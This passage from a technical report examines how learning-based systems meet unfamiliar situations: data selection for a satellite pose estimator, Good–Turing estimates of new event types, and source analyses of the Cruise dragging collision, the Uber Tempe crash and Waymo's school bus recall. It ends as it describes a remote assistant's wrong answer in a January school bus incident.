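A small satellite has no fleet to supply further examples and may reach a ground station only briefly. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) examines how to choose images under these limits. The paper's network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation (its pose) from a camera image. The images are simulated for ExoRomper, an experiment on the Slingshot 1 satellite in which cameras face a movable model spacecraft.

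Storing and transmitting images, having experts label them and retraining the network all take resources. Operators also want to test each version before they use it, so they update the network in batches. They have to choose which images in each batch to label.

Choosing the most novel images is an obvious answer. The team measures novelty with SCOD, the uncertainty method that Elhafsi and colleagues used for comparison. SCOD considers how firmly the training data determined the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A covariance matrix V describes how much each weight could still vary, alone or together with others. A second matrix, F(x), describes how strongly the output for image x responds to small changes in the weights. The uncertainty is approximately

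U(x) ≈ tr(F(x) V)

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose a network had only two weights, with variances of 0.01 and 1. An image whose output depends only on the first weight, with a sensitivity of 4, gets a score of 0.04. An image that depends equally strongly on the second weight gets a score of 4, because training left that weight much less certain.

The highest scores may all belong to the same kind of image. If Earth appears behind the spacecraft in ten frames, labelling all ten may use up the budget while a lens flare goes unlabelled. The team's method, DS-SCOD, therefore gives each image i a vector Lᵢ that represents how its label would inform the network. Images that depend on the same weights have vectors in similar directions. The method chooses weights cᵢ, none of them negative, that minimise

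‖Σᵢ Lᵢ − Σᵢ cᵢLᵢ‖²

The first sum is the information from labelling every image, and the second is the information from the chosen ones. The method also keeps the total weighted length of the vectors unchanged. Images with a weight above zero go to the labeller, and the method stops after a fixed number of steps so that there are no more of them than the budget allows.

For example, three images might have the vectors (4, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), where the first two show Earth and the third shows a lens flare. If only two can be labeled, choosing the longest vectors gives the two Earth images. No weighting of these two can represent the flare, so the smallest possible error is 8. If the method chooses the first and third images instead, it can give the first a weight of 1.75 to represent the second as well, which reduces the error to zero.

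This calculation accounts for diversity more explicitly than novelty, because the published formula for Lᵢ uses the output's sensitivity to the weights but leaves out V, which records what the original training data had already determined.

The team trained the network on 300 images with empty space in the background. They then ran it on 100 batches of 20 images, which mixed empty space, Earth and lens flares, with up to 10 percent of the pixels degraded to imitate an ageing camera. After each batch, the researchers looked up the correct poses for the chosen images and retrained the network on them. They measured its error on each batch before this retraining, so they always tested it on images it had not yet learned from.

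Random selection improved the network, selection by SCOD score alone worked better on average, and DS-SCOD worked best for a given labelling budget. The paper plots the advantage over random selection but doesn't give a number for it. Its main numerical result is that DS-SCOD performed about as well as labelling everything while using half the labels. With budgets between 40 and 75 percent, DS-SCOD often left part of the budget unused.

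Half the labels is still about 1,000 images, more than three times the original training set. An operator who can label only a few dozen would be below the range tested in the experiment, which started at 5 percent, or one image per batch. The experiment also provided the correct poses immediately. A real satellite might take hundreds of images while its operators waited for a ground contact, labelled the data and tested the update. Banerjee and colleagues suggest adding such a delay in future work.

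The paper also mentions catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The procedure retrains the network on the newly labelled images, which could cause such forgetting. Because the mixed sequence still included empty-space images, serious forgetting would have lowered the average score. Testing the network separately on the original kind of image after training it on flares would have measured forgetting directly.

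A detector's false alarms also waste transmissions. Howard, Barrett and Kunze, in *Don't Blindly Trust Your CNN*, combined three novelty measures for images from planetary exploration and nuclear decommissioning, and report that up to 67 percent of the flags were correct. Even at that rate, a rover that transmitted every flagged image would spend a third of its transmissions on false alarms. Finding an unfamiliar rock may justify accepting them, since such finds are part of a rover's scientific mission.

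### Recorded and simulated rare scenes

Most researchers have neither a fleet nor a satellite and depend on public data. In 2025, Waymo released the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, which contains 4,021 driving segments selected for situations that occur less than 0.03 percent of the time in everyday driving. Human raters judged possible paths through the scenes, and a system's score depends on how closely its planned path matches the ones they preferred. This is fairer than comparing the plan only with the recorded path, because there may be several safe ways around an obstacle. But the scene doesn't react to the plan, so a good score has the limitation Elluswamy describes.

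Simulation can provide scenes that no car has recorded. CleanTechnica lists three uses from Tesla's 2021 presentation: hard-to-find situations, such as people chasing a dog on a highway; hard-to-label ones, such as a dense crowd; and tests in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Tesla's newer world model can also alter a real recording. In one example, a car that stayed in its lane in the original cuts across in front of the Tesla, and the rest of the scene stays the same.

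A simpler method adds one difficulty to existing images. Schmidt and colleagues added fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on roads, to test detectors on both problems at once. Such combinations are useful to create because they occur less often than either difficulty alone. If fog occurs on one drive in 50 and road debris on one in 1,000, independently of each other, both occur on only one drive in 50,000.

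Many tools can generate simulated scenes, but there is much less evidence that these scenes improve driving. NVIDIA, which sells computing hardware and software to car makers, offers synthetic data for rare events in *Autonomous Vehicle Model Development*, but this is a product announcement. Elluswamy's examples show that Tesla can generate convincing scenes, but they don't compare a network trained with them to one trained without them. Banerjee and colleagues made a comparison, but used only simulated images.

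Adejumo and colleagues trained their detector on computer-generated clips, and it did much better on variants of familiar scenarios than on other scenarios. A network trained on a thousand simulated versions of a car cutting across may learn a great deal about that situation but little about a fallen power line. To measure the benefit of simulated scenes, developers would have to train two otherwise identical networks, one with the scenes and one without, and test both on real recordings of situations that were in neither network's training data.

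### Whether new situations run out

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and co-author of *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argues that fixing surprises one by one may never make a system safe enough. If the surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a fleet keeps encountering new ones at almost the same rate after each fix.

Supporters of scale answer that a large fleet can encounter much rarer situations than a test programme can. Elluswamy puts driving with Tesla's software at more than 10 billion miles. In the earlier illustration, with 10,000 kinds of hazardous event, a fleet driving that far would meet each kind about 100 times and would probably miss none.

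But the tail could be longer, with more kinds of hazardous event. The table varies only the number of kinds and keeps the total rate at one hazardous event every 10,000 miles.

| Kinds of event | Each occurs once in | Share of kinds met in 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 million miles | Practically 100% |
| 1 million | 10 billion miles | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 trillion miles | 1% |

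A million miles of testing could hardly distinguish these three cases, because in each one nearly every event would be of a different kind from the others.

Some real hazards are more common than others. If the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to k⁻ᵃ, with a greater than 1, the probability that the next event is of an unseen kind shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−1/a) after n events. If a is 2, engineers need four times as many events to halve this probability. If a is 1.25, they need 32 times as many. New situations keep appearing in both cases, but progress from collecting them is much slower in the second.

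This arithmetic assumes that a car can handle only the kinds of event it has met, but the stronger case for scale is that a network trained on enough varied driving can also handle new kinds. In slides on driving models, Vanhoucke writes that "performance scales with model size and data", citing a 2025 paper on motion forecasting and planning. In a more striking example, Elluswamy says that Tesla's first release in China used no Chinese data, and he shows a car running it reversing along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass.

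If that claim is accurate, it shows that driving skills can transfer to unfamiliar roads. It doesn't give a failure rate on those roads, and a company naturally selects its best videos. The scaling result also concerns average performance, which could keep improving while the car still responded poorly to an event that occurs once in a billion miles, because such a rare event contributes almost nothing to the average. Koopman's argument is weakest where unfamiliar situations resemble familiar ones and require the same response, and strongest where the required response differs despite the resemblance, as with an empty car at an intersection and one about to move.

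Developers can estimate from their own records how often to expect something new. The Good–Turing estimate comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N is the number of recorded events and n₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once, then

P(next event is of a new type) ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a developer has 10,000 flagged events, and 120 of them are each the only example of their type. The chance that the next flagged event is of a new type is about 120 / 10,000, or 1.2 percent. At 1,000 flagged events a day, the developer would expect about 12 events of new types over the next day.

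This works because the next event from the road should be as likely to be new as one of the 10,000 events, picked at random, would have been if compared with the rest. The chance that the rest include no event of the same type is 120 in 10,000. The developer doesn't need to know how many types exist, a number nobody knows.

The estimate assumes that events are independent. If 40 cars flag the same mattress on a highway, a type that should count once is counted 40 times, which makes the estimate too low. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates first and define types consistently. Elluswamy shows one Tesla waiting for chickens to cross a road and another backing away from geese that are standing still. The second case is a repeat if the type is "birds on the road", but new if types are defined by the response the car needs to make. Very fine definitions make almost every event unique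 and push the estimate towards 100 percent.

The estimate also leaves out anything that the triggers miss. It does not measure how dangerous the new types will be, and one new kind of barrier may matter more than a hundred new kinds of roadside advertisement.

Most importantly, the next event has to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. New vehicles, traffic laws and road markings break that assumption gradually, and a software update can break it at once. Suppose the updated car handles the types that made up 90 percent of the flags, and the detector no longer flags them. New types would rise from 1.2 to 12 percent of the remaining flags, even though nothing on the road had changed. Converting the result into new types per million miles is safer, because the number of miles doesn't depend on what the detector flags.

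Expanding the service area also breaks the assumption. If 10 percent of flagged events come from a new city, where 15 percent are of new types, and the rest come from the old area at 1.2 percent, the overall chance that a flagged event is of a new type is about 2.6 percent, more than twice the estimate. A separate count for the new city would show the difference between the two places, but it would start with almost no data. After the first flagged event there, n₁ and N are both 1, so the estimate is 100 percent.

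## Cruise's 2023 pedestrian collision and the search for its causes

A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often new types of event will occur, but needs a source analysis to find out why the car was unprepared for one. One of the most detailed public examples concerns a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She suffered severe injuries.

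Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. The public copy of Exponent's review is heavily redacted to protect business information. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports and recommends assuming that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

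### From the crosswalk to the final stop

At 9:29 p.m. the two cars were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left. After the light turned green and both set off, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Cruise's software had been tracking her correctly for half a minute. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi first touched her.

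| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed | Robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph | Soon predicts that she will cross its lane |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph | Keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph | Has predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph | Predicts that neither will enter its path |
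| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | She is lying in its path | 19.1 mph | Detects occupied space, steers right and brakes |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing | Continues braking |
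| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 | Starts to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| +5.8 | It is dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph during the manoeuvre | Detects mismatched wheel rotation and begins to stop |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 | Has not identified a person under the car |

The robotaxi's prediction model, a neural network, forecast where the pedestrian and the Nissan would go. The planning software checked both forecasts against the robotaxi's path and found no conflict. According to Exponent, it did not account for a possible collision between the pedestrian and the Nissan. After the Nissan struck her, the pedestrian tumbled over its hood and roof, and the software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

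### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped in time

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. Software that reacted when the Nissan hit her would have had 2.1 seconds to spare. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even with that earlier reaction. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, unless it allows about two seconds for recognising the danger.

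The Nissan's brake lights were another warning. They came on 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, according to Exponent's summary, or 0.1 seconds after she separated from the Nissan, according to its detailed reconstruction. Either way, the Cruise vehicle could still have avoided her by braking when they came on.

Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumes that a driver at night takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard and then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. But this total overstates the time needed, because a braking car covers less ground as it slows. By Exponent's 0.78-second limit, a driver who began braking within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have avoided her, so the fastest drivers in Exponent's range might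 have done so, though most would not.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that a machine may accelerate towards a pedestrian because it predicts with high confidence that she will be gone in time, then excuses the machine because a human could not have reacted fast enough. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing its lane, and Koopman says this may have breached California's rules on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. If the robotaxi had held back, it would also have been slower and farther away when she landed.

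### Why it moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software made the car either stay put or pull over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, the software used the tracks of nearby objects from just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close that the car's body hid all of her from the lidar except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, for which the response was to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

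The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should not have moved it. However, its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop. According to Exponent, the car moved because both errors occurred together.

The software did not classify her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference at this stage because it treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. The car still drove off after hitting her. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped early because her body was obstructing a rear wheel, which put the software into a degraded state. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

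Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman argues that because the car had just lost track of a pedestrian and then had a collision, it should have stayed stationary until a person approved any movement. Such a rule requires neither a novelty detector nor a correct diagnosis of where the pedestrian is, but cars will sometimes block traffic while they wait for an answer.

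### Five kinds of source

The York diagram covers three reasons a system may be unprepared: the situation lay outside the ODD, the training data lacked it, or the model failed to learn it. The Cruise collision shows the need for two more: the specified behaviour or the priority between rules may be wrong, or a fault or software change may cause the failure.

| Possible source | Evidence in the Cruise collision |
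|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | Weak: an ordinary city street, below the speed limit |
| Missing from the training data | Plausible, but nothing public confirms it |
| In the data but not learned | Plausible, but nothing public confirms it |
| Wrong behaviour or priority specified | Strong for the dragging, moderate for the first impact |
| Fault or software change | No hardware or software fault found, but an error in the map |

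An operational design domain (ODD) can hardly exclude pedestrians hit by other drivers the way it can exclude snow or highways, because the robotaxi cannot predict where those collisions will happen.

Determining whether the intermittent tracking came from missing data or failed learning would require access to Cruise's training data, because the tracking would look the same in either case. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". This suggests that the scenarios they had verified did not include this situation, though the training data may have.

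The case for a wrong specification is stronger because the relevant rules are public. The planner checked for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path but not for collisions between other road users that could end up in that path. The post-collision rule let the car move while the position of a possible person was uncertain. The lidar's blind spot is probably a specification problem too, because retraining cannot recover measurements the sensor never made, but engineers can avoid making a dangerous manoeuvre depend on them.

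Hodge and colleagues list faulty sensors and software among the causes of a shift in a model's inputs, so investigators need to check for faults before attributing a failure to the model. Exponent reviewed 19 work orders for the car. One, from the morning of the collision, was to recalibrate the right front camera, and tests afterwards confirmed that the problem was gone. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the collision.

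A recent update is also an unlikely cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers software released from October 2021 onwards, so the behaviour had probably been present for up to two years. Waymo's later problem with stopped school buses, by contrast, began with an update.

A single accident can have more than one of these sources. Exponent said it could not assign a single root cause to the whole incident. Correcting either the map or the detected location of the impact would have prevented the dragging, but correcting the location would be more useful. Even with a perfect map, a robotaxi that had a collision in an inner lane could still have misclassified the impact and pulled over with someone underneath. Engineers should therefore ask which correction would prevent the most future accidents, as well as which error came first.

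### What each method can prove

Engineers usually begin with log replay, stepping through the recorded sensor data alongside the software's outputs or rerunning the software on the same data. Exponent used Cruise's viewing tool, Webviz, to examine the robotaxi's perception, predictions and plans frame by frame. Replay can prove what the software registered, such as the side impact, and in what order, but it cannot show why a neural network lost track of the pedestrian or what would have happened if the network had kept tracking her.

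Counterfactual simulation changes one thing and recalculates the outcome. Exponent's stopping-distance calculation is a simple example. Cruise says in its recall filing that, with its software update, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was. That claim is fairly easy to test, because the update changes what the car does only after the impact, and the recording is an accurate input up to that point. Testing earlier braking is harder and would need simulated sensor data, as in Tesla's replay of the pedestrian walking a dog. A counterfactual can show that a change would have been enough to prevent the accident under the simulation's assumptions, but not that the lack of that change was the only cause.

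Simulation can also help estimate how often a failure will recur. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating comparable situations, and concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The filing does not explain the calculation. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 5 to 39 percent, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

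Engineers can find when a failure began by running the same recording through older and newer software releases and looking for where the behaviour changes. If 100 releases lie between a good version and a bad one, they can find the responsible release in about seven runs by testing the middle one and halving the range each time. This works only if the failure persisted once it appeared. Engineers still have to work out which change in that release caused the failure. An older version may also have passed by luck, for instance because it drove more slowly and never reached the critical moment.

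To distinguish missing data from failed learning, engineers can search for the training examples nearest to the failed case, using the same feature vectors as the distance-based detectors. If the nearest examples to a pedestrian tumbling off a car all show people walking upright, the data probably lacked the situation. If they include many correctly labelled people falling or lying down, the model probably failed to learn from them. But if the search uses the features of a failed network that confuses people on the ground with debris, it may return pictures of debris even though the dataset contains people lying down. Searching the labels as well can guard against this.

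Data attribution estimates how much individual training examples influenced a particular output. The direct method is to retrain the model without an example and measure the change, but repeating this for millions of examples takes too much computation, so engineers rely on approximations. The most convincing test for a gap in the training data is to add suitable examples, retrain the network and try it on similar cases kept out of the training. Even an improvement would not prove that the original data had no such examples, since adding more can also help a model learn something it had not learned from the existing ones.

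Exponent lists vehicle data, video, design documents and interviews with Cruise's engineers among its evidence, but not the training data. It could therefore establish that the tracking had failed, but not whether more training data would have helped.

### Uber's collision in Tempe

A wrong specification was easier to identify after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly.

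The pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Pedestrians were not rare on that stretch of road. The city later counted 66 in one day, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number. More images of pedestrians would have helped little while the design did not account for them outside crosswalks.

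The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, which was too late to avoid the pedestrian. It was designed not to use emergency braking just to reduce the force of a crash. Instead, it relied on the human operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds would have halved that speed.

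The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash and the company's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber's software had at times classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, which amounts to a novelty flag, but the car did not slow in response. Cruise's software correctly tracked the pedestrian in its crash until another car hit her. Better classification might have helped Uber's car earlier, but it would not have stopped Cruise's car from pulling over, because the post-collision rule already treated her as a possible person.

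### The remedy and the delayed disclosure

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide two days later and then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, which Cruise installed in its supervised test cars and promised to install in the driverless fleet before service resumed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) dates the restart of supervised driving to 14 May 2024.

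The 2023 recall covers only what the car does after a collision. It does not require the software to anticipate that a pedestrian hit in the next lane may land in front of the car, or to slow the car for someone in a crosswalk. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, was investigating more broadly how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians. It had two reports of crashes and had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

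Evidence of the dragging existed from the first night, but it was slow to reach the people who needed it. The first clips that the car sent to remote assistance, 3 and 14 seconds long, did not include the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, but Cruise's incident team first rated the event as minor. According to Quinn Emanuel, word of the dragging first spread through the company at 3:45 a.m., after an engineer examined data from the remote assistance centre. The complete video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28. Developers can avoid part of this delay if a collision trigger saves everything up to the car's final stop and the system sends the recording straight to the investigators.

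By that morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. Cruise met several regulators that day and played or tried to play the full video, but did not point out the dragging. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Koopman notes that Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

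Cruise's engineers did not need outside help to find the side-impact error, so disclosure mattered more for people outside the company. A regulator who knew only about the first impact would have investigated braking and missed the pull-over rule, and could not have asked other companies whether their cars might respond the same way. Regulators also needed the information to judge whether the fleet should keep running while Cruise investigated. The fleet ran for another 24 days. If, for illustration, 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would have covered about 2.3 million miles. At Cruise's estimated rate, the chance of another such collision over that distance would have been between 2 and 20 percent.

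A paralegal with little oversight drafted and filed Cruise's first report to NHTSA, although Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft that omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve each future accident report, and that Cruise file a correction whenever it learns something important.

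## Waymo and stopped school buses, a failure introduced by an update

Waymo's failure with school buses began with a software release in August 2025, whereas Cruise's pull-over rule was an old one. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars would slow or stop for the bus, then drive past it while the signals were still active.

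Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and had updated their software before filing, so none had to go to a workshop.

### An old rule and a new prediction

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August changed how another part of the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

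Waymo gives no example of a wrong prediction. The software may have predicted that the bus would set off, so that a car waiting nearby seemed to be blocking the bus.

The feature had existed before the August release without causing this behaviour. The failure therefore came from both a software change and a wrong priority between rules, two of the five kinds of source that the Cruise collision illustrated. The new prediction method may have been more accurate on average, and a test of prediction alone would then have shown an improvement.

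With Waymo's remedy, the car no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This is probably a better fix than restoring the old prediction method, because the car should stay stopped even if a later release makes the same kind of wrong prediction. The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so outsiders can't attribute any later change in the number of violations to the new priority alone.

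### Why a novelty detector could miss it

Waymo's cars had encountered stopped school buses before and had slowed or stopped for them. An autoencoder would probably have reconstructed the image of the bus accurately, and a catalogue with an entry for stopped school buses would have classed the scene as known. In Waymo's June 2026 recall, by contrast, the software failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

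The new element was an interaction within the software. A novelty detector that examines only the camera image scores a scene the same under every software release, so it cannot detect a change that is only in the software.

Engineers could instead log how often the software classifies the car as impeding a bus whose stop arm is out. A jump after a release would be a clear warning, but somebody has to think of logging that combination beforehand. Running the new release in shadow mode requires less foresight. Software would flag each moment when the old release would wait and the new one would go, and engineers would find the school bus cases among those flagged.

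A regression test could also have caught the failure before release if the recorded scene ran long enough, since a test that ended once the car had stopped would have passed. Replay is unusually reliable here because the waiting car's cameras stay where they were in the recording until the car moves, and moving fails the test. Waymo does not say in the recall report what tests it ran on the August release.

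### Detecting a failure by its rate

In October 2025, Waymo's engineers were analysing an increase in how often its cars passed school buses with the stop arm extended, and the analysis led them to the cause. Engineers can count such events without knowing why they happen, but they need a way to distinguish a real increase from chance variation.

If events happen independently at a steady average of λ a week, the number X in any one week follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of k or more events is

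P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σⱼ e^(−λ) λʲ / j!

where j runs from 0 to k − 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet normally passes two school buses a week improperly. The formula gives a probability of 0.0011 for eight or more, so chance alone would produce such a week about once in 900 weeks, or 17 years. An operator that investigates every week with at least eight events would rarely waste its time.

| True average per week | Chance of eight or more in a week | Average wait for an alarm |
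|---|---|---|
| 2 (nothing has changed) | 0.11% | 900 weeks |
| 4 | 5% | 20 weeks |
| 8 | 55% | 2 weeks |

This threshold detects a fourfold increase quickly but could take months to detect a doubling. Adding up several weeks of data reveals smaller increases but takes longer.

An operator would track many kinds of event besides school buses. With 1,000 kinds, each expected twice a week, the same threshold would produce about one false alarm a week. Engineers reviewing records could reasonably handle that, and it is far below the hourly false alarms of the detectors that score every camera frame.

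The expected number of events should also scale with the number of stopped school buses the cars encounter. Austin's school year began on 19 August 2025, one day before the date of the faulty release. After a summer with few school buses on the road, the raw count would have risen even without the release. If a fleet improperly passes one stopped bus in 2,500, it should expect two events in a week with 5,000 encounters and four in a week with 10,000. Eight or more events would be a strong signal in a week with 5,000 encounters, but with 10,000 they would happen by chance about one week in 20.

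Comparing two releases over the same weeks avoids this difficulty. The August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, so for a few weeks some cars probably ran it while others ran its predecessor. Suppose both groups met the same number of stopped buses and eight improper passes occurred, all by cars with the new software. If the release made no difference, the chance that all eight would involve those cars would be (1/2)⁸, or one in 256. The school calendar could not explain such a result because it affected both groups.

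A rate of illegal passes is only as reliable as the method for identifying them. If a car does not detect the stop arm, its own log may not record a violation. Austin's school district had a separate record because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but without a comparable record, that would be weak evidence of how the cars behaved there.

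### From the first event to the recall

Most of the dates below come from Waymo's account in the recall report.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Waymo has deployed the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Engineers analyse the increased rate, find the cause and develop a correction |
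| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Field monitoring detected the 22 September event, which Waymo later identified as the first known case of the recalled behaviour. The company links the behaviour to 12 citations, dated 25 September to 14 November, and to no collisions.

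Waymo decided on the correction 38 days after the first event, and it took another 18 days to reach every car. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

People outside Waymo were finding the same pattern. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, and reasoned that similar incidents had likely happened before, given the number of miles driven. *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (Hoodline, 2025), which relays the Austin American-Statesman, reports that Austin's school officials contacted Waymo in late October after their cameras had recorded a dozen violations. Waymo dates its own analysis only to October, so it is unclear whether the company began before these inquiries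 or in response to them.

### Violations during and after the fix

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

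These five violations show that Waymo's reassurance was premature, but not that the hotfix failed. The cameras had recorded all 19 violations by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout ended on 17 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have temporarily narrowed the ODD. Four days later, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo kept its cars running. A district spokesperson told Community Impact that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations" (*Waymo recalls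 software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025).

An unfinished rollout was a weaker explanation for a violation on 1 December. The bus had been showing its red lights for nearly a minute and students were boarding when the car passed, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

That month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the test lasted four hours. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo described the work as collecting data on various light patterns and conditions. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" after the test.

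The test could help Waymo with unfamiliar lights, but it could hardly show that a rare failure had been fixed. If each car approached a bus every two minutes, the test would include 240 approaches. If the software still failed once in 2,500 encounters, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be about 9 percent.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. If the five added since November all came after the rollout, they are weak evidence of improvement. If six of the intervening weeks were school weeks, the old average of 1.5 a week would predict nine violations, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time even without any improvement.

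### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the January violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on 12 January and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

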